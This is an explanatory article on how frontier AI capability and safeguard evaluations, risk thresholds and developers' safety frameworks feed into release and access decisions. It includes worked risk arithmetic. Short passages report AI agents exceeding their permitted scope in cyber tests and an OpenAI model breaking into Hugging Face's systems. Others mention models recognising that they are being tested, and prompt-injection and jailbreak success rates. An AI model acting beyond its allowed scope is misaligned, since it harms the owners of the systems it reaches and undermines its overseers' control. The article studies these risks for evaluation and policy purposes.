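# Turning AI capability evaluation results into deployment and access decisions

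## What is measured, what is decided, and the steps between

Companies that build AI models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some governments also run tests. After seeing the results, a company decides whether to release a model to everyone, limit who may use it, delay it, or withdraw it after release, and a government may also intervene. Most of these models are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

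A test result is not enough to settle a deployment or access decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that capability tests examine what a model can do, and that their results "alone cannot express risk". Two models with the same score may differ in how dangerous they are, because one sits behind working filters and anyone can download and alter the other. Two companies that agree about the danger may still disagree about how much of it to tolerate.

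### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked models to take over its research systems. The models had no login credentials, and AISI had planted no weakness for them to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the result shows their underlying ability, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

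A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around a model, such as trained refusals and filters that screen requests and answers, prevent misuse or unwanted actions. The AI safety startup Gray Swan tests models against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These results go out of date easily. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises repeating the test when the protections change, the model gets further training, or someone connects a new tool to it.

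Other tests examine behaviour, checking whether a model stays within its instructions when working on its own. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which limits how far the count applies to real work.

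A model's score on a test may not reflect how it behaved during the run. When AISI reviewed 122 earlier runs of its cyber tests, it found 19 cases, across 10 runs, in which an agent (a model acting through software tools) had gone beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these cases. A count of solved tasks would not have revealed any of the 19. AISI had given the agents live internet access without telling them explicitly what they could and could not do with it, and OpenAI reports that AISI names this as a possible contributing cause.

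A model's capability score depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out its full ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes teams that keep versions of a model with weakened refusals and try to match the effort a real attacker would make. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation on certain agent tasks mattered far more than differences between model versions. So a low score may mean that the model is weak or that testers didn't bring out its full ability, and even a perfect score may understate what the model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying of the two Astra models that "their capabilities likely exceed" what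 AISI had shown.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with what they could otherwise use. The usual design, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it in its work on biological safety, is a randomised trial in which one group gets the model and the other gets internet search and existing tools. If 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory procedure with the model and 20 of 100 finish it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring a person and model together, because a fixed set of questions tests the model alone and misses harm that develops over a long exchange. But uplift trials have their own distortion, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, materials and a place to work, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

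A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of capability or risk to required protections. Early UK government guidance on frontier AI described a process in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each, and prepares to pause if those protections are not ready. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks, which differ considerably in what happens once a model reaches a threshold.

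### From a score to a restriction

The route from a test to a limit on access has five links:

1. a score;
2. a claim about the model's capability;
3. an estimate of risk, given the model's users, its safeguards and the alternatives to it;
4. a judgment that the risk is or is not acceptable;
5. a choice of restriction.

Each step adds something that can't be inferred from the previous one, and different people usually supply it. Zero Energy illustrates most of this.

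The evaluator supplies the score. For GPT-6.2 Astra it was 12 successes in 12 runs, on one network, under conditions AISI chose.

To make a claim about capability, the evaluator infers something wider from those runs, usually with help from specialists in the field. AISI made the fairly narrow claim that the models can, without human help, compromise a simulated and hardened company network that has no known attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists four gaps between this and the wider claim that the models can break into well-defended companies. Nobody was watching the network and responding to the attack. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to work to reach. The network had no cloud services, which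 most organisations now use. These gaps don't make the score wrong, but the wider claim needs evidence from somewhere else.

Estimating risk requires information from outside the test. Most of it comes from threat experts: intelligence and police analysts, biosecurity specialists, and network defenders. The Frontier Model Forum lists the factors that determine risk as uplift, the number of people who might misuse the model, how likely they are to try, and how likely an attempt is to succeed in real conditions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, likewise treats capability as one of three factors, along with the source of the threat and the setting in which the model operates.

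In the Zero Energy case, the outside knowledge came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. That second opinion rests on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, so more runs in Zero Energy could not have produced it. AISI noted that its test did not require an attacker to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold, or avoid or outpace the defenders.

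Whether a risk is acceptable is a question of values that a better estimate does not answer. Inside a company, an executive or a small group of them must weigh the expected harm against the benefits of release and consider who would bear each. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may separate these decision-makers from the testers, so that the testers can work without direct pressure from the project, and that the decision-makers are formally responsible for any remaining risk. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to manufacturers, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Courts become involved when someone disputes whether a decision met a legal standard. For AI, there is little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research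 Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk as something researchers still need to work out.

A finding is a statement of what a test showed, with its conditions and uncertainty stated, such as "GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs with its safeguards off." A verdict is a decision by an authorized body on whether a legal or policy standard is met.

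After a risk is judged unacceptable, someone still has to choose a restriction. The options include checking users' identities, filtering requests, capping usage and withholding the model, which differ in cost and in how much risk they remove. Product and security staff usually propose the measure and an executive approves it, unless a regulator or court imposes one. The risk estimate then has to be revised, because the restriction changes who uses the model and what they can get from it. For this reason, developers commonly assess a model's capabilities first and then its protections, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes.

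A company often seems to go straight from a capability claim to a set of protections, because its safety framework prescribes those protections at that capability level. The company took the two steps in between, estimating the risk and judging it intolerable, when it wrote the threshold, possibly long before the model existed.

### One score, two decisions

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The example is invented, but the score is realistic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that strong models of spring 2026 scored between 48.6% and 71.4% on the expert-level tasks in AISI's suite. Suppose too that the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities well, and that everyone accepts their claim that it can exploit common weaknesses in small networks that nobody is actively defending.

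Threat experts expect 2,000 people a year to attempt a serious attack with the model if anyone can download it. Each makes one attempt, and with the model 5% of attempts succeed. Without the model, these people would use the best free alternative. The number of successful attacks that the release adds is therefore

added attacks = attackers × (success rate with the model − success rate with the alternative).

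The company has decided to accept no more than 20 added attacks a year. In one hypothetical setting, several free models already solve about 60% of the same tasks, while in another the best free model solves 15%.

| | Similar models already free | No similar model free |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 60% |
| Capability claim | exploits common weaknesses in small, undefended networks | the same |
| Success rate with the alternative | 4.8% | 1% |
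| Risk estimate for open release | 2,000 × 0.2% = 4 added attacks a year | 2,000 × 4% = 80 added attacks a year |
| Judgment against a limit of 20 | acceptable | not acceptable |
| Choice | open release | vetted access |

Vetted access means the company keeps the model on its own servers and checks who its customers are. If 100 of the 2,000 attackers pass the checks, the second setting yields 100 × 4%, or 4 added attacks a year, which is within the limit. Vetting users in the first setting too would cut added attacks from 4 to 0.2 a year, but it would shut out many students and small security firms to keep attackers from something they can already get elsewhere.

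A different judgment about the acceptable limit can also change the decision, even when the estimate stays the same. Suppose a second company faces the first setting with the same estimate of 4 added attacks, but sets its limit at 2 because many of the likely victims are hospitals running old systems they cannot quickly repair. It chooses vetted access. Neither company has made a mistake about the model, and further testing would not resolve their disagreement.

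The alternatives also improve over time. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. At that pace, the second setting could turn into the first in about half a year. A company that counts only added attacks would then have an argument for dropping its checks, even though the 2,000 attackers would be as successful as before.

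Whether that is a good case depends on the baseline, and developers have not agreed on one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline with one that counts only the risk a model adds to what already exists. If the company's limit of 20 applied to all successful attacks made with its model, open release would fail in both settings, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. Counting only the added risk avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Ten successive releases that each add 4 attacks a year would all pass a limit of 20, but together they would add 40.

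## Setting the threshold before testing

The limit of 20 added attacks a year in the example above offers little protection if the company sets it after seeing the score. Once a model is ready and customers are waiting, the people deciding on its release have a strong incentive to conclude that its risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that fixing the limit in advance makes this motivated reasoning harder. An early limit also lets the company start on protections against biological or cyber misuse before the results come in. These may take a long time to build, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), so a company that waits for the results may not have them ready in time.

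### Working backwards from the decision

Evaluators are often tempted to use whatever tests already exist. Several teams have measured models' hacking ability with puzzles from a public student competition, some of which need only general computer science, so a good score on them reveals little about danger. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, propose starting from the decision and working back to the test:

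1. Name the decision, who will take it, and how they will use the results.
2. Describe the threat (who would do harm, to what, and by which route) and narrow it to a concrete scenario.
3. Find the abilities that the attacker lacks and the model could supply.
4. Set the level at which such an ability becomes dangerous, in a form that a test can detect.

Gekker and colleagues give the example of an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the results. The official cares only about their own country over the coming year. These limits save work, since a country without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. Gekker and colleagues then assume that the attackers are insiders, developers who work for the infrastructure operators.

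That assumption determines what to test. Insiders can already program and they know the site, so neither general programming nor researching a target from outside is a critical ability. They lack the skill of moving from one machine they control to more important machines on the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement. In the example, the model reaches the threshold if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. Evaluators can run this test against the security products that operators in that country have to use.

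Scoring also depends on the threat. Evaluators should count only complete attacks if the concern is a model acting alone. When the concern is a person getting help from the model, giving credit for each part of the attack makes more sense, because the person may be able to do the rest.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure and to correspond closely to the threat, so that a model reaching it makes the harm more likely. They also want experts who look at the same results to agree on whether the model has reached the threshold. Disagreements about the definition do far less damage during design than after the results are in.

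The 10% figure is a working assumption with no derivation, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines still need experimental validation. The threshold also applies only to the scenario it was set for. A model that falls below it could still help outsiders, who need research skills that the insider test doesn't measure. Gekker and colleagues accept that nobody can list every threat before testing, and recommend refining the list as testing goes on.

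### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 10% figure is a capability threshold because it describes what a model can do. A risk threshold describes how much harm someone is willing to accept, and at what likelihood. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Industries that use two limits like these commonly require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

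Koessler and colleagues describe two ways of using a risk threshold. A company can use it directly to decide whether to go ahead with a planned release, by estimating the release's risk and comparing the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds protections and estimates again. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way.

Alternatively, a company can use the risk threshold earlier, to help set a capability threshold. It maps the routes from a capability to a harm in a risk model, then looks for the level of capability at which the expected harm would exceed the risk threshold. Reaching that level triggers extra protections, so the company only has to test the capability of each new AI model. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which requirements power plants must meet.

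Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They argue that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. Past incidents are few, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. Capability test results are much less uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that capability thresholds have become the most common kind because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and more closely related to it than the amount of computing used in training, which is at best a first filter.

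However, a company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately, with no common unit of harm, can't tell whether they permit the same amount of risk, and it may put most of its effort into the smaller danger. Koessler and colleagues also observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but neglect how likely that is. The resulting thresholds may be too strict, since attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

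But risk thresholds don't eliminate motivated reasoning, because a company that can no longer move the limit still has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have separate assessors estimate each step on the route to harm. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because the public bears the risk.

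### From accepted harm to a test score

The insider example can show how the indirect method works. All the figures here are invented. Suppose the official will accept $50 million a year in added damage from insider attacks. The condition is

attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success ≤ accepted damage.

Rearranged, it gives the highest success rate that the official can accept:

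success rate with the model ≤ success rate without it + accepted damage ÷ (attempts × damage per success).

The operators employ 40,000 developers, and 1 in 2,000 of them attempts an attack each year, for a total of 20 attempts a year. A successful attack costs $25 million on average, and 2% of attempts succeed without the model. The last term is then 50 ÷ (20 × 25) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, so the official can accept a success rate of up to 12%.

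That 12% is the success rate in real plants, and evaluators need the equivalent rate in a test. Real networks have staff watching them and other obstacles that a test may lack. If half of the attacks that work in the test would also work in a real plant, the capability threshold is a 24% success rate on the lateral movement test.

The table shows how this threshold changes if one input is wrong by a factor of five. "None" means the damage would stay within the accepted level even at a perfect score.

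| Input | Value | Basis | Threshold if five times lower | Threshold if five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted added damage a year | $50 million | a value judgment | 8% | none |
| Attempts a year | 20 | a staff count and a guess about motives | none | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $25 million | a guess from a few past cases | none | 8% |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | a guess that a trial could improve | 21% | 40% |
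| Share of test successes that carry over to real plants | 50% | a guess that exercises could improve | none | 12% (at the maximum of 100%) |

The number of staff is the only input that anyone can simply count. Estimates of the others could plausibly be off by a factor of five, and people can disagree by far more about how much harm to accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

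The scope of the limit also matters. The $50 million covers only insider attacks, so an official with a fixed tolerance for all cyber damage would have to divide that tolerance among several scenarios. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same.

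So the arithmetic can't justify 24% over, say, 15%, but it is still worth doing because it lets the official see what the threshold depends on. If police discover that 100 insiders a year attempt attacks, the official knows to lower the threshold to 8%. A company that picks a capability level by judgment alone also assumes some number of attackers and some amount of damage, but outsiders can't see those assumptions, and the company may not know when to revise them.

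### The wording of the developers' thresholds

Published thresholds contain few numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model needs adequate protections before release if it reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

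Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, replaced version 2.2 in February 2026. Its thresholds include CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons, and another for AI research and development. The table compares OpenAI's wording with phrases from Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's version 2.2, both as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic entry describes how well the protections must work once a model is over a threshold.

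| Developer and level | Wording | Words no test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in general | capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" | "significantly" |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "reasonably", "relevant" |
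| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | a superhuman research agent, or a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "superhuman", "generational" |
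| Anthropic, version 2.2, protections | attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophe | "greatly" |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | "heightened risk of severe harm" | "heightened", "severe" |

A test can measure an uplift of 10 percentage points, but someone has to decide separately whether that is "meaningful". "Hardened" also requires judgement. AISI described its Zero Energy network as hardened although it had switched off some Windows protections, so two experts could reasonably disagree about whether success there counts towards OpenAI's cyber thresholds. Gekker and colleagues want people to have this dispute before the test. Other parts of the wording are easier to check, such as whether a model worked without human help.

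The comparison with 2021 gives OpenAI a fixed baseline for biological and chemical capability, so better tools from competitors don't make a new model look harmless. OpenAI may still relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

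OpenAI does use numbers at one stage. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels chosen beforehand to show that a model may have reached High or Critical. The framework does not publish the values, and passing one does not determine the model's classification. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, considers the results along with all the other evidence. It may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. This is sensible given how imperfect the tests are, but it means that an outsider who knew every score still could not predict the classification. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by the outside critic ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but underspecified, partly because OpenAI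 doesn't state how confident it must be that its protections work.

A model may also reach a threshold before the developer has specified adequate protections for it. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Until it had specified adequate protections for that level, the prescribed response was to halt further development. OpenAI had still not made the update in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. OpenAI was also dealing with a July incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under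 way. Much of the existing framework dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* uses the term "safety cases" for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them on 28 September, so the April 2025 version appears to remain in force. Google DeepMind has made smaller changes. It sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added another kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains.

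### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% if the framework did not mention the matter to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. A firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it.

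Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% and the lowest score was Cohere's 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The companies did especially badly on stating how much risk they accept. None of the twelve combined a severity of harm with a probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it does not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% on that criterion. xAI's misuse threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, also without a probability. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% on numerical standards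 for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's protections).

These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score poorly, while one that ignores its own promises could score well. A clear threshold could also earn credit even if it were far too high. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its policy, so the result doesn't describe its current one.

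### Are risk models too weak for numbers?

The Frontier Model Forum, a developers' group, answers the complaint about missing numbers by arguing that aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little historical data, may face new kinds of failure, and can't easily model how a system will interact with society. The insider calculation supports this argument. If a plausible error in one guess can move the threshold from 24% to 8%, or remove it altogether, a published probability of catastrophe would look much more precise than it is.

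The reply is weaker as a defence of stating no limit at all. How much harm to accept is a value judgment, and a company can make it without a good risk model. OpenAI and xAI have already put numbers on severity. Koessler and colleagues agree that the estimates are unreliable but still urge companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, as one consideration among several. A stated limit would at least let outsiders ask whether a capability threshold is consistent with it, and notice if the company later raised the limit. A developer could still fairly object to using the limit as a strict rule when nobody can tell whether a release is within it.

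Some of the missing numbers don't depend on a risk model. A company can measure how often jailbreaks succeed against its safeguards and commit to a maximum success rate. Capability thresholds can also include numbers, as OpenAI's one-fifth figure for self-improvement shows.

The assessment offers the developers some support. Combining every company's best practices would produce a score of 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. That gap is consistent with risk analysis being harder, but it could also reflect a shared reluctance to commit. xAI's framework looks more like a case of reluctance. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 dropped them. By then, according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. This shows why a company might prefer verbal descriptions to specific thresholds,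 though one case doesn't establish a motive.

A number also has to measure the right thing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate within one company, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity might suit Altman and Brockman's concern about a system too capable for people to understand or control. It is a poor threshold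 for the case of the insider at the power plant, because no particular value corresponds to being able to cross the network and wipe a server.

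## What a test score shows about a model's capability

A capability threshold is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a model has reached it. A score may be too low because the testers used the model badly, or too high because the tasks were easier than real work. Evaluators can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

### From results to a capability level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* sets out a method for converting many test results into a single level. Irregular is an AI security company, and its method works as follows:

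1. Write distinct tasks at several levels of difficulty. Each task needs a clear score, a known list of the abilities it requires, and conditions that others can reproduce.
2. Run every task several times, because a model's performance varies between attempts.
3. Calculate the success rate at each level of difficulty and plot the rates as a curve. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle range and ends near zero.
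4. Take a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. This is the model's capability level.
5. Compare the model's levels in different abilities with what each threat requires. An attacker may have several routes to the same harm, and the model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one route.

Irregular gives the example of an AI agent attacking a large corporate network with no human help. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails does not pose this threat. The risk is very different if the model also has basic skill in exploiting vulnerabilities and moving between machines.

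Irregular acknowledges that a single number discards information, and the choice of cut-off can change that number a great deal. METR, the evaluation organisation, uses a similar method to calculate a model's time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

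chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the expert's time, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

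METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025 and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for a 50% success rate and about 30 minutes for an 80% success rate.

The right success-rate cut-off depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only a 10% success rate, because 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. But attempts at the same task are often not independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 10% success rate could mean that a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. Retrying would then not help the attacker, so evaluators should publish results for each task as well as the average.

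### Which claims a result supports

Irregular's method gives a model's level on a particular set of tasks. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), proposes three steps for judging whether such a result supports a wider claim. The first is to decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim explicitly, and the third is to check whether the evidence supports it.

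For the last step, they ask five questions:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Do its results agree with an established standard?
- Does it measure the intended ability, or something else such as skill at taking tests?
- Do the results hold in other settings?
- What happens when people interpret and use the results?

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. Some developers have cited high GPQA scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning.

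| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Support, according to Salaudeen and colleagues | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | mostly supported | clear guidance on interpreting the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | not yet enough | more subjects, and open-ended questions |
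| It has general graduate-level reasoning | largely unsupported | other kinds of reasoning, comparison with established tests, and tasks outside science |

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and their framework has no rule for how much evidence is enough, but it does expose assumptions. In the earlier example of insiders attacking infrastructure, the 24% threshold depended on a guess that half of the attacks that work in a test would also work in a real plant. A better score on the same test could not confirm that guess, because it concerns whether results hold in other settings.

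The brief mainly addresses companies that exaggerate what their models can do. In a safety evaluation, a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to understate what the model can do, so a claim that it can't do X also needs evidence.

### Weak elicitation and too few runs

A low score supports the claim that a model lacks a capability only if the testers made a serious effort to get a high one. The clearest sign that they haven't drawn out the model's full ability is a score that keeps rising as they allow more computing time or improve the tools. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, which suggests that a higher limit would not have changed the result much.

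The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, had a bigger effect. METR estimated a horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical, but testers who had used only Codex would probably have reported less than half the horizon that METR found with its own scaffold.

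When evaluators run a test too few times, the confidence interval for the model's success rate is wide or isn't reported at all. Suppose the model in the insider example fails all ten attempts. A model whose true success rate was exactly at the 24% threshold would do this about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that the model being tested has reached the threshold. If the model being tested failed all of 60 attempts, evaluators could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 5%.

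More runs of the same task do not make up for having few tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of AISI's runs on the Zero Energy network, which implies a success rate on that network of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The runs provide almost no information about how its success rate would vary across other networks. METR usually runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and its intervals are still wide. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR attributes much of this uncertainty to which tasks happen to be in the suite.

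### Tidy tasks and tests at their ceiling

Test tasks are usually tidier than real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Citing METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents and that few of them carry a penalty for mistakes. He concludes that the results provide almost no information about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity.

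METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check, which is one sign of this problem. It also notes that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems have made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in those companies' real research work than on benchmarks. His argument relies on what the companies chose to release, and he notes that Anthropic has not published comparable detail.

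Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly, so its measurements carry some information about progress. But an official should not read "12 hours" as 12 hours of a professional's ordinary work. METR treats its estimates as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice. That suits its concern with agents working alone, but a person who helps the model past its mistakes might achieve more.

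A test is at its ceiling when models solve even its hardest tasks. The upper bound on a model's estimated capability then becomes very high or disappears. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. METR marked all estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

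Another sign is that the remaining failures come from faulty tasks. When METR examined failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it identified seven faulty tasks, some of which assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this correction is biased because it looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed.

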